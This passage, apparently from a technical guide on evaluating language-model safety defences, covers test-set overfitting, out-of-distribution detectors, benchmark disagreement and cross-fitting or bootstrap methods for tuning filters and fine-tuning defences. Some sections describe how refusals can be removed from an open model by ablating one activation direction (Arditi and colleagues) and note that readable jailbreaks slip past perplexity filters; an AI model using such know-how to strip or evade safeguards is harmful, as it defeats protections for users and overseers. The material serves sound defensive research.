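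Competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants compete to build the best predictive model, offer a better test of the effect of reusing a test set. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random, so differences in difficulty are less of a problem. Participants see their score on the public part after each submission, and their scores on the private part determine the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

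They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average public score was within two points of the private one, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. They also examined the top 10% of submissions in the four largest of these competitions, where adaptation should be strongest. The public and private scores agreed closely in two of them, while the public scores were about one point too high in the third and too low in the fourth. With a finer statistical test, they did find more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting may have occurred.

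Five competitions had much larger differences. One was not split randomly, and another had about 4,000 test recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part contained between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Setting them aside was sensible for judging popular competitions, but it removed the competitions closest in size to safety benchmarks. Such small sets also produce large random differences, so the outliers do not prove that adaptation was the cause.

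These findings still surprise researchers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, reviews both studies and concludes that overfitting from reuse was not the main problem. Recht and colleagues suggest two explanations. Researchers may build only on clear improvements, which limits how much they learn from the test set's quirks. Their models may also be so similar that choosing the top scorer gains little from luck. The image networks did make many of the same errors, but the experiments could not settle which explanation is right.

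### Applying the results to sets of 100 to 500 prompts

None of these experiments used a safety benchmark, so the size of the inflation for defences is an extrapolation. The statistical cause is the same whenever someone chooses by a score on a limited sample. If the Delft gaps of 0.5 to 1 standard errors also hold for a search among 30 configurations of a defence, the inflation at a true harmful-response rate of 9% would be:

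| Prompts | Standard error | Expected inflation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 points | 1.4 to 2.9 points | 6.1% to 7.6% |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 1.0 to 2.0 points | 7.0% to 8.0% |
| 400 | 1.4 points | 0.7 to 1.4 points | 7.6% to 8.3% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 0.6 to 1.3 points | 7.7% to 8.4% |

An inflation of one percentage point also matters more for safety benchmarks than in most of the experiments. On MRPC, tuning on the test set reduced the best model's error from 13.8% to 12.8%, a relative fall of 7%. On 100 harmful prompts, such tuning could make the harmful-response rate look 16% to 32% lower than it is.

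The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle mostly depended on large test sets. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, see little cause for concern when a test set has at least ten thousand examples and researchers design all their models before using it. Designers of defences often meet neither condition, and random errors are five times as large on 400 prompts as on 10,000.

Tuning on the test set should inflate some defences' scores less than the table suggests. Each configuration in the Delft experiment was a new model trained from a new random seed, which leaves more room for luck than choosing between neighbouring thresholds of one filter.

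In the Delft search, Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 configurations at random, without reacting to earlier scores. They warn that manual tuning, or automatic methods that learn from earlier results, could produce larger gaps. The evidence on automatic methods is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that two of them raised the odds of overtuning by about 9% and 21% compared with random search, but made it less severe when it happened.

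Kaggle participants revised their entries in response to their scores, across tens of thousands of submissions in some competitions, and the inflation stayed small. But the website showed them only a total score and kept the test labels secret. A designer using a safety benchmark with no validation split can read every prompt that got past the defence and revise the defence to block those prompts. None of the experiments measured how much this kind of revision inflates a score.

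The stable rankings also depended on conditions that comparisons of defences often lack. On each benchmark, all eight architectures had the same hyperparameters and 30 tries, and each choice was based on a single score. Defences can differ much more in what there is to tune. A filter may have one threshold, while a method that edits weights may have a separate setting for every layer, so the same number of tries can inflate their scores by different amounts. Many designers also have to keep over-refusal below a limit, so chance variation in measured over-refusal can affect the choice too. Equal tuning is still much fairer than unequal tuning, but it does not guarantee the right order when two defences are only a point apart on a few hundred prompts.

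## Settings tuned on one kind of harmful prompt and tested on another

A larger benchmark reduces sampling luck, and a validation split keeps that luck from inflating the reported score. Neither prevents settings from fitting the topics, wording or attack type that the benchmark's makers happened to choose. If every prompt in a benchmark is a blunt one-sentence request, both halves of a random split will contain only such requests. A defence tuned on one half can pass on the other and still fail on requests of another kind.

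Suppose a filter adds two scores, one for alarming words and one for the overall meaning of the request. The designer chooses how much weight to give the alarming words and, for each weight, sets the blocking threshold so that over-refusal is 5%. The table gives hypothetical harmful-response rates, without sampling error, for two kinds of prompt.

| Weight on alarming words | Blunt requests | Indirect requests |
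|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 31% |

A designer whose benchmark contains only blunt requests will choose 0.8. Tuning the setting on the test prompts might make the rate look like 6% instead of 7%. A validation split would correct that one-point error, but neither the split nor adding more blunt requests would reveal the 31% rate.

The rate is 24 points higher on indirect requests than on blunt ones. Of those points, 11 arise because indirect requests are harder to catch even at the best weight for them, and the other 13 come from tuning on blunt requests instead. If half of all real harmful requests are indirect, the overall rate is 15.5% at a weight of 0.2 and 19% at 0.8, although 0.8 looks almost twice as safe on the benchmark.

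### Detectors of unfamiliar images

The best-documented case of this problem comes from image recognition. A network trained to sort photographs into classes will assign a class to any input, even random noise, often with high confidence. Researchers therefore build detectors that flag inputs unlike the training images, known as outliers or out-of-distribution inputs. Designers of these detectors are in much the same position as designers of safety filters, because they usually need examples of outliers to set the threshold but don't know which outliers will turn up in use.

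Researchers used to tune and test a detector on outliers from the same dataset. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets instead:

1. Choose a source dataset, such as photographs of animals and vehicles, and build the detector on its training images.
2. Choose a dataset of outliers, such as handwritten digits, and tune the detector to separate them from source images.
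3. Test the detector on new source images mixed with outliers from a third dataset, such as pictures of clothing.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination and average the accuracy.

The study used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, which gave 46 pairs for the old test and 308 triplets for the new one. Half of the test images were outliers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

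The simplest method was an ordinary classifier trained to tell source images from outliers. It was almost perfect on the two datasets it was trained with, including their validation images, but its accuracy on a third dataset averaged 68%, where guessing would score 50%. A random split would not have revealed this failure, since the validation images came from the same two datasets as the training images.

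Harder test images cannot explain much of this drop. Each outlier dataset was used in turn for both tuning and testing, so the outliers in the two evaluations were about equally difficult on average.

The classifier is an extreme case because it adjusted millions of weights to fit one kind of outlier. Shafaei and colleagues found that the old test exaggerated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers. Methods with a single threshold have much less freedom, but they were still unreliable. ODIN, which slightly alters each image and then applies a threshold to the network's confidence, did best on larger and more realistic images, but its accuracy on them averaged below 80%.

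### How the choice of outliers changed the results

A follow-up from the same year, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019), isolated the effect of tuning more clearly. It tested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those typical of each class. Both have several hyperparameters, while the paper's own method has none that need to be tuned on outliers.

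The next table shows results for one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The test outliers are photographs of house numbers. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random outlier as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-100 image, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Tuned on house numbers | Average when tuned on other outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence alone (nothing to tune) | 77.4% | 77.4% |
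| ODIN | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| Scaled cosine, the new method (nothing to tune) | 96.9% | 96.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN by almost five points when the designer could tune on the right outliers. Otherwise it did worse than using no special method at all. (The published caption describes the rows behind the last column as tuning sets. They are almost certainly test sets, because the scores for the detector with nothing to tune match its test scores elsewhere in the paper.)

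The effect was smaller with a second network, where the Mahalanobis score fell from 98.0% to 86.7% but stayed ahead of ODIN's 83.1%. No single outlier set was always best for tuning. Tuning on similar photographs or on noise worked best for detecting resized photographs from another collection, while tuning on handwritten digits or letters worked better for detecting pictures of clothing.

A method without hyperparameters still involves design choices. Techapanurak and colleagues compared several versions of their design on resized TinyImageNet photographs, one of their test outlier sets, and the version they proposed scored best. It also did well on most other outliers, so this comparison cannot explain all of its advantage.

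Newer detectors still depend on the outliers used for tuning. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (February 2026) tuned several leading detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, and found that the detectors' ranking could change with the set. The outliers that OpenOOD supplies for tuning come from collections that also appear among its test outliers, so part of the benchmark tests detectors on the same kind of outlier they were tuned on.

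Mondal and colleagues propose making outliers from the training data, so that the designer doesn't have to guess what real outliers will look like. For a network that recognises ten classes, they train copies with between one and five classes left out, and treat images from the missing classes as outliers. They choose the detector settings that work best on average across many such copies, then apply them to the original network.

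They compared this with tuning on random-noise images and on familiar images altered to confuse the network. The scores below are for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with handwritten digits as the test outliers.

| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 7 | 51.8% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| ReAct | 1 | 66.3% | 73.0% | 77.3% |
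| KNN | 1 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 82.6% |

When tuned on noise, the detector with seven settings was barely better than guessing. Among detectors with only one setting, ReAct's score varied by 11 points, while KNN's hardly moved. A designer therefore cannot assume that a defence with a single threshold will transfer to new prompts.

Across all the experiments, leaving out classes helped most clearly with detectors that had three or seven settings. For detectors with one setting, no tuning method was consistently best. The paper also overstates one result from an ImageNet experiment. It says that PLF did best with left-out classes on all five outlier sets, but its table shows this for three.

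The method can also do worse than tuning on good outliers when they are available. Compared with tuning on OpenOOD's own outliers, it lowered PLF's average score on CIFAR-10 by 3.0 points for outliers that resemble the training images and by 2.0 points for the rest. It also requires training many copies of a network, which Mondal and colleagues acknowledge would take a lot of computation for language models. They tested only image networks.

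The size of these effects probably does not carry over to defences for language models, because handwritten digits and photographs differ more than two collections of harmful requests usually do. But a random split fails for the same reason, since designers of defences also tune on a few kinds of input and must protect against others.

### When two safety benchmarks disagree

Tuning works by comparing versions of a model and keeping the safer one, so it matters whether different benchmarks agree about which version is safer. In June 2026, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, reported a case in which they did not. They fine-tuned four models on five ordinary datasets and measured harmfulness on 1,840 prompts from four sets:

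- SORRY-Bench supplied 440 prompts in 44 narrow categories of risk.
- BeaverTails-Eval supplied 700 prompts in 14 categories.
- BeaverTails-Intent consisted of 500 prompts that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent. When the researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand, they agreed with 78.
- XSTest supplied its 200 unsafe prompts.

After Llama-8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems also used to test SafeMERGE, its harmful-response rate was well below the original on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Both tests used the same models and the same judge, Llama Guard 3, so the difference must come from the prompts. The paper does not establish whether their topic, wording or something else was responsible.

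Some of the difference could be chance. The original model's rate over all the prompts was about 5%, and at that rate the standard error on either set is about one percentage point. Each result for the fine-tuned model was an average over four training configurations, which reduces the error from training but not the error from having only 440 or 500 prompts.

How much such a disagreement matters depends on the decision. On all four sets, harmfulness generally declined during fine-tuning, so a designer choosing when to stop training might make a similar choice with any of them. But a designer deciding whether the fine-tuned model needs a defence at all could reach opposite conclusions from SORRY-Bench and BeaverTails-Intent.

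The main results for SafeMERGE contain a similar disagreement. Djuhera and colleagues measured these harmful-response rates for Llama-3.1 before fine-tuning on GSM8K, and after fine-tuning with each defence:

| Defence | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| SafeInstruct | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| RESTA | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| RESTA-Instruct | 13.5% | 7.2% |
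| SafeLoRA | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8% | 6.3% |

All four rivals left the model less safe on DirectHarm than it was before fine-tuning, but safer on HEx-PHI. The rivals' differences on HEx-PHI are at most one point, so they could easily be random. Even so, SafeLoRA looks clearly worst on DirectHarm and about average among the rivals on HEx-PHI. A designer choosing a defence from this table would be wise to consider both columns.

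Removing obvious warning words from AdvBench and HarmBench prompts can also change how safe a model appears.

Switching benchmarks also doesn't correct the judge's errors if the same judge scores both. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen-4B, after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, and the most accurate version of the model had a measured harmful-response rate of 48.7%. SafeLoRA lowered this rate to as little as 4.5%, but some of the drop may have come from answers becoming more coherent rather than less harmful. Single-letter answers were unfamiliar inputs for Llama Guard, and it would probably mislabel them on any set of harmful requests.

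### SafeMERGE's thresholds on telecommunications tasks

Djuhera and colleagues offer some evidence that SafeMERGE's settings transfer to new conditions. They recommend similarity thresholds between about 0.6 and 0.8 as defaults. They also fine-tuned models on three telecommunications datasets, TeleData, TeleQnA and TSpecLLM, and report that SafeMERGE again restored safety while keeping most of the models' ability at the task.

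Fine-tuning on telecommunications standards may move the layers differently from fine-tuning on school mathematics, so it is a reasonable test of the argument that the right threshold depends on how far the layers move. If a threshold of about 0.7 still works, its success does not depend narrowly on the mathematics dataset.

But the test probably used no new kinds of harmful prompt. DirectHarm and HEx-PHI are the only sets of harmful prompts that Djuhera and colleagues name for measuring safety, and their conclusion refers to two safety benchmarks for all the experiments. In the image experiments, this would be like changing the source dataset but keeping the same outliers.

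HEx-PHI is a more relevant check because it played a smaller part in the tuning. SafeMERGE outperformed all its rivals on HEx-PHI in five of the eight model-task combinations and tied for first in another. This suggests that the settings work beyond DirectHarm, although both benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests.

### What a new split, benchmark or attack can show

A designer can test for fit to one kind of prompt only by changing the features that the setting may have fitted.

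| Test | What changes | What usually stays the same | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random split | The individual prompts | Topics, wording, attack type and judge | The score holds for more prompts of the same kind |
| New benchmark | The prompts, and often their topics and wording | The judge, and often the attack type | The setting also works on another collection of requests |
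| New attack type | The way the requests are disguised | Often the underlying requests and the judge | The defence does not rely on features of a single attack |

A poor result on a new benchmark is harder to interpret than a good one. Suppose a tuned defence has a harmful-response rate of 8% on a held-out part of the benchmark used for tuning and 14% on a new benchmark. With 200 prompts in each, the six-point difference has a standard error of about three points, so it is probably not just chance, but the new prompts may be harder.

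Running the undefended model on both sets helps to separate these explanations. If it gives harmful responses to 30% of the first set and 50% of the second, the defence removes 73% and 72% of them respectively, and there is little sign of a poor fit. If the undefended rate is 30% on both, the defence removes only 53% on the new set, so it is less effective there. To find out whether the chosen setting is the cause, the designer would also have to run the rejected settings on the new prompts and see whether one of them does clearly better.

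A second benchmark may also be little more than a new random split of the first if both contain short, direct requests on the same topics. RESTA's success on three further sets of harmful questions is stronger evidence than success on one would be.

Testing on a new attack type matters most for defences that respond to the form of a prompt. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter would have succeeded again on a fresh sample of near-random attack strings, but readable attacks got past such filters.

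Djuhera and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their tests of SafeMERGE because they wanted to study the safety lost through fine-tuning, and because jailbreak tests need separate methods for producing the attacks. That is a sensible limit for their study, but it means the 8.8% applies only to direct requests. Even a good result against one jailbreak would be weak evidence that the defence could withstand an attacker who knows how it works and writes prompts to defeat it.

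## Choosing hyperparameters when no validation split is supplied

A designer with only one undivided set of harmful prompts can still choose a threshold or weight without inflating the reported score. The best procedure depends mainly on the number of prompts and on whether the defence learns from them. With any procedure, the designer should fix the list of configurations and the rule for choosing among them before anyone looks at the responses used to compute the reported score.

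### Making a fixed split

The simplest solution is to make the missing split by hand:

1. Sort the prompts by category of harm, such as fraud or weapons.
2. Within each category, group prompts that ask for nearly the same thing.
3. Assign whole groups at random to a tuning part or a reporting part, in the same proportion for every category, and record the random seed.
4. Run every configuration on the tuning part, choose one, and run only that one on the reporting part.

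Sorting by category matters most for small categories. If 10 of 400 prompts concern weapons, a random fifth of the set will contain none of them about 10% of the time. Different categories may also need different settings. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has its own direction in the model's activations. But steering a model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so this is only indirect evidence that the best setting varies by category.

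If near-duplicate prompts fall in both parts, the reporting part is no longer independent of the tuning part. If the 400 prompts are really 200 requests, each worded in two ways, a random half-and-half split would separate about 100 of the pairs, so about half of the reporting prompts would have a near-duplicate in the tuning part. Near-duplicates also make the score less precise than it looks. If both wordings of a request always get the same result, 400 prompts provide only as much information as 200.

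The next table shows how precision depends on the way 400 distinct prompts are split. The standard errors are calculated for a true harmful-response rate of 9%. The last column uses the earlier example of 20 configurations whose errors are independent and whose true rates average 9%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

| Tuning and reporting prompts | Standard error in tuning | Standard error of the reported rate | Average true rate of the chosen configuration |
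|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 320 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points | 8.4% |
| 200 and 200 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 8.2% |
| 320 and 80 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 8.0% |

Moving from a 20/80 split to a 50/50 split improves the choice of hyperparameters by about a quarter of a point but widens the 95% margin of the reported rate from about 3 points to 4. The 20/80 split is therefore better for most papers, although neither split can distinguish two defences one point apart.

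A fixed split requires no extra model runs, but the reporting part works only once. If a designer dislikes the reported score and goes back to try other settings, the reporting prompts become tuning prompts. Redrawing the split with a new seed until the score improves has the same effect.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, made a split of this kind in each of 15 benchmarks. Their defence finds a direction in a chat model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and uses it to edit the weights of fine-tuned versions of that model. Using a stratified split with a fixed seed, they found the direction on about 60% of each benchmark's prompts and scored the defence on the other 40%. They took 320 prompts from HarmBench, which leaves about 128 for scoring.

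They acknowledge that this design, like any random split, measures generalisation only within the same benchmarks. Splitting each benchmark separately can also leave a request in the fitting part of one benchmark and a paraphrase of it in the scoring part of another.

Some selection may remain in Han and Takahashi's headline results as well. They compared six versions of the defence on the held-out prompts, and the two they feature have the highest average scores in both families of small models. If they picked these two for their scores, they used the held-out prompts to make the choice. They publish the results for all six, so readers can see how large the search was.

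### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets the designer tune a defence without setting aside prompts that could be used for evaluation. The designer divides the set into five parts, or folds, chooses a configuration on four of them and scores it on the fifth. The designer repeats this until each fold has been held out once. Every prompt then counts once towards the reported rate, and no configuration is scored on the prompts used to choose it.

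Suppose a designer writes three wordings of a safety instruction and tests each on the same 20 prompts. For each wording, the table lists by number the prompts that drew a harmful response.

| Wording | Prompts 1–4 | Prompts 5–8 | Prompts 9–12 | Prompts 13–16 | Prompts 17–20 | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 6 | none | 15 | 18 | 15% |
| B | none | 6 | 9, 11 | 15 | none | 20% |
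| C | 2 | 6, 7 | none | 15 | 20 | 25% |

With test-tuning, the designer would choose A and report 15%. Cross-fitting uses the same 60 labels differently:

| Held-out prompts | Harmful responses on the other 16 (A, B, C) | Wording chosen | Its harmful responses on the held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 3, 4, 4 | A | 0 |
| 5–8 | 2, 3, 3 | A | 1 |
| 9–12 | 3, 2, 5 | B | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2, 3, 4 | A | 1 |
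| 17–20 | 2, 4, 4 | A | 1 |

The total is 5 harmful responses on 20 prompts, or 25%. In the third round, B looked best only because the two prompts it fails on were missing, and it then produced harmful responses to both. With so few prompts, a gap of ten points between the two estimates is mostly noise. With 400 prompts, the gap would normally be much smaller.

If the designer chooses by harmful-response rate alone, the cross-fitted rate can never be lower than the rate of the best configuration on the full set, meaning the one with the fewest failures in total. In each round, the chosen configuration has no more failures than the best configuration on the four folds used for selection. Since it cannot have fewer failures in total, it must have at least as many as the best configuration on the held-out fold.

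Cross-fitting needs no new model runs if the defence did not train on these prompts and the designer has already labelled every configuration's response to each one. A designer who searched the full set with 20 configurations and 400 prompts will already have all 8,000 labels, and the remaining work is a few lines of code. A designer who also limits over-refusal should divide the harmless prompts into folds too, and apply the limit to four fifths of them in each round.

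The 25% estimates how well the tuning procedure works, here the rule "take the wording with the fewest failures on 16 prompts", rather than how well wording A works. The designer would still choose wording A for actual use because it did best on all 20 prompts. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* that misunderstandings about this are common. People often ask which round's model to use, but the final choice is made using all the data rather than taken from any one round. The estimate is slightly pessimistic for that choice because each round had less data to choose with.

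In the earlier example of 20 configurations with unequal true rates, cross-fitting on 400 prompts would give about 8.0% on average, close to the chosen configuration's true rate of 7.9%. The cross-fitted rate's standard error would be roughly 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the 20/80 split, and each choice would use 320 prompts instead of 80. A single 20/80 split, such as the check on SafeMERGE, is one round of this procedure with the proportions reversed.

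Evidence from ordinary machine learning also favours rotating the held-out data over using a single split. Schneider and colleagues describe a comparison on 64 datasets in which tenfold cross-validation left a smaller gap between the tuning score and the score on new data than one held-out set did.

Cross-fitting fails when the list of configurations already contains information about the held-out prompts. A designer who reads all the failures and writes a new wording to fix them has used information from every fold. Changing which fold is held out cannot undo this, because the designer can no longer write that wording from only four fifths of the failures. Designers who revise a defence by hand need a fixed split and should not read the reporting part until they have finished.

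### Nested cross-validation for defences that train on the prompts

If a defence learns from the benchmark prompts, the labels in a simple table no longer suffice, because the defence may do well on a prompt only because it trained on it. A filter that learns from labelled requests is one example. RESTA, which trained on answers to 100 questions from its own benchmark, is another. For such defences the designer has to repeat the training as well as the choice:

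1. Hold out one fold.
2. Use ordinary cross-validation within the other four folds to choose a configuration, training a new version of the defence each time.
3. Train the chosen configuration on all four folds and score it on the held-out fold.
4. Repeat with each fold held out, and average the scores.

The extra layer is expensive. With K folds and C configurations, if the inner search rotates through the remaining K − 1 folds, Tsamardinos and colleagues count

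models trained = K²C + K + 1

including the final model. Five folds and 20 configurations require 506 training runs, and ten folds require 2,011. If one run takes half an hour, the five-fold version takes about ten days on a single machine.

If this takes too many runs, designers can divide the prompts once into a training part, a tuning part and a reporting part. Comparing 20 configurations then takes 21 runs, the last of which retrains the chosen configuration on the training and tuning parts together. However, holding out prompts for selection leaves fewer for training. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of another type of classifier, in which setting aside an additional set for the final choice made the chosen models worse on new data.

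Nested cross-validation gives an accurate estimate only if every step that uses the prompts happens inside the rounds. If a designer trains each configuration with five random seeds and keeps the best one, that choice must be made within the four training folds. Choosing a threshold, a judge or a list of features earlier on the full set brings the bias back. Near-duplicates do even more harm here than with cross-fitting, because a trained filter can learn the wording of a request and recognise a near-copy in the held-out fold.

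If the defence trains only on data from outside the benchmark, as SafeMERGE's safe model does, nested cross-validation is unnecessary. The designer can treat each trained version as another configuration in an ordinary cross-fit. This works only if the training data contain no copies or paraphrases of the benchmark prompts.

### Bootstrap correction of the best score

Tsamardinos and colleagues offer a cheaper way to correct the best score, which repeats the choice many times on random samples of the labels. On the table of three wordings it works like this:

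1. Draw 20 prompts at random from the 20, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts come up more than once, and about seven do not come up at all.
2. Choose the wording with the fewest harmful responses on the drawn prompts, counting repeats. In this example a tie goes to the wording listed first.
3. Record that wording's harmful-response rate on the prompts that the draw missed.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and average the recorded rates.

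Suppose one draw misses prompts 1, 5, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 19. Among the drawn prompts, B fails only on prompt 6, A fails on 6 and 18, and C fails on four different prompts. The rule chooses B, which fails on three of the seven missed prompts (9, 11 and 15), so the recorded rate for this draw is 43%.

Over many draws, the rule chooses A about 77% of the time, B about 17% and C about 6%. The recorded rates average about 20%, between the 15% that a test-tuned paper would report and the 25% from cross-fitting. Averaging removes the dependence on how the prompts happened to be split into five folds. That split put both of B's particular failures in one fold, which raised the cross-fitted rate.

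Tsamardinos and colleagues tested the correction on simulated results for 50 to 2,000 configurations and 20 to 1,000 examples. The uncorrected best score overstated accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points, with the largest errors on the smallest sets. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap was too pessimistic, by 1.3 points more than nested cross-validation on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 examples. Some pessimism is expected because each bootstrap draw contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which leaves the selection rule less data for choosing a configuration.

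The correction also works for defences that train on the prompts, as long as each prompt's label comes from a version that was not trained on that prompt. Ordinary cross-validation produces such labels with KC + 1 training runs, or 101 in the example where nested cross-validation needs 506. Tsamardinos and colleagues found it better to use any spare computing time to repeat the cross-validation with new folds. Ten repeats took about as much computing time as the nested version and usually selected a better model when there were at least 40 examples.

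They also describe saving computation by dropping clearly losing configurations before the search ends. With 500 examples, this typically made the search two to five times faster and rarely reduced accuracy much. With 100 or fewer, it sometimes discarded good configurations, and in the worst case the final model was about 9% worse. They suggest waiting for at least 50 results per configuration before dropping any, which leaves little computation to save on a benchmark of 100 prompts.

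An older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani needs no random draws. For each fold, it subtracts the lowest rate of any configuration from the overall winner's rate. It then adds the average difference to the winner's overall rate. In the example, A matches the best rate in four folds and is 25 points above it in the last, so the correction is 5 points and the corrected rate is 20%. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against this method because it was erratic on small sets. The corrected rate always lies between the original error rate and twice that rate, whatever the true bias.

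Bootstrapping is least useful for a perfect score, where a correction matters most. A configuration with no harmful responses on the whole set also has none in any random draw or among the prompts left out of it. If it also wins any ties with other configurations, the corrected rate is 0%. Cross-fitting has the same problem. After a search that ends in a perfect score, the designer should either use new prompts or report the upper limit for the best of several configurations, which is about 6 ÷ n for 20 independent configurations tested on n prompts.

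Labels for the same prompt must stay together in the draws. If the designer sampled three responses to each prompt, a draw should include all three or none, and the same applies to groups of near-duplicates. Otherwise the rule may choose a configuration on one response and score it on another to the same prompt, which makes the correction too small.

### Tuning on a different benchmark

A designer can also tune on a different benchmark and keep the whole of the original for reporting. For instance, they might choose a merging weight on HarmBench's 100 validation behaviours and report results on all 400 DirectHarm prompts. This removes selection bias from the reported score and keeps it comparable with earlier papers that used the whole set. If the tuning prompts are easier than the reporting prompts, the designer may choose a worse configuration, but the reported rate for that configuration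 is still unbiased.

An early example comes from research on attacks. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses. They wanted to show how easily someone could remove refusals from an open model, but their method of choosing a setting would suit a defence equally well. They used separate prompts for each step:

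| Use | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing candidate directions | 128 from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC | 128 from Alpaca |
| Choosing one direction | 32 from HarmBench's validation behaviours | 32 from Alpaca |
| Reporting results | 100 from JailbreakBench and 159 from HarmBench's test behaviours | 100 from Alpaca |

They calculated a candidate direction for every layer at each of several positions at the end of the prompt, which gives at least 160 candidates for the 32-layer version of Llama-3. From the candidates that met conditions such as causing little change in the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, they chose the one whose removal made refusal least likely on the 32 harmful prompts. The search took about an hour for their largest models.

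Arditi and colleagues chose among many candidates using only 32 prompts. They measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with a typical refusal, such as "I cannot", and averaged that over the prompts instead of counting refusals. This continuous score can separate two candidates even when the model refuses none of the 32 prompts with either. Any luck in the choice did not carry over into the reported results, because those came from other prompts.

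They removed instructions that appeared in more than one of their sets, but exact matching would leave paraphrases in place. They also filtered out harmful prompts that the unmodified model seemed unlikely to refuse. That makes sense in a study of how to remove refusals, but a designer who copied this step for a defence would discard requests that the defence should stop.

Tuning on another benchmark fails when the two sets differ in a way that affects the best setting, as Mondal and colleagues found with image detectors. Tuning on several benchmarks together can reduce this risk and also increases the sample size. But a designer who tunes on each benchmark separately and reports the version with the best final score is again choosing hyperparameters using the prompts meant for reporting results.

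### One default for every model and task

Fixing the settings in advance and using them everywhere avoids the search, so it requires no tuning prompts or extra runs. It also gives users the score they can expect if they apply the defence without adjusting it. RESTA comes close to this, since it uses the same two values for all its models.

Han and Takahashi followed a similar rule for the strength of their weight edit. They started at full strength, as earlier work had, and lowered it only if the model's output broke down on a few prompts from the fitting data, which were not used for the reported results. They kept one strength for each version of the defence, apart from adjustments for one model family and for larger models, and never tuned it on the held-out scores.

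Default hyperparameters won't suit every model. On eight fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model, one version of the adapter raised the average score for safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability by 2.3 points. The average fell for three of the eight models, by between 1.1 and 2.0 points. Han and Takahashi expect that tuning separately for each model would improve some scores, but people could then no longer reuse the adapter without tuning, which is its main practical advantage.

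Default settings can also make a comparison unfair to rival methods. Han and Takahashi ran one rival, SafetyLock, at the same strength on all eight models, and its over-refusal score worsened by 13.8 points. A lower strength might have done less damage, so this result is weak evidence of how SafetyLock performs at its best.

Tuning on a small benchmark helps only modestly. In the example with 20 configurations, tuning on 40 prompts lowers the average true rate from 9% to 8.6%. Tuning can also select settings worse than the default, as it did in some of the runs Schneider and colleagues analysed.

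A default hyperparameter value isn't neutral if someone chose it using the same benchmark that is now used for testing. A researcher who borrows a SafeMERGE threshold of 0.7 and tests it on DirectHarm hasn't tuned anything, but the value still comes from a search on DirectHarm. The researcher could instead report results on a benchmark not used in that search, with no extra effort.

### Setting a threshold from harmless prompts alone

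For a filter with a single threshold, the designer can decide how many false alarms are acceptable and ignore the harmful prompts until the end. The steps are short:

1. Collect harmless prompts that resemble those of real users.
2. Score them with the filter and sort the scores.
3. Set the threshold so that the filter blocks the chosen share, for example the 10 highest-scoring prompts out of 200 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.
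4. Run the filter on all the harmful prompts and report the result.

As with the Gemini researchers' filter, the harmful prompts had no influence on the threshold, so the reported rate is free of selection bias and is measured on the whole benchmark. Lowering a threshold can only block more harmful prompts, so the rule "lowest harmful-response rate with at most 5% over-refusal" always selects the lowest threshold that meets the limit, which designers can find using only harmless prompts.

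The method also makes comparisons fair. A researcher can set every filter to 5% false alarms on the same harmless prompts, then compare harmful-response rates to see which filter catches more for the same burden on ordinary users.

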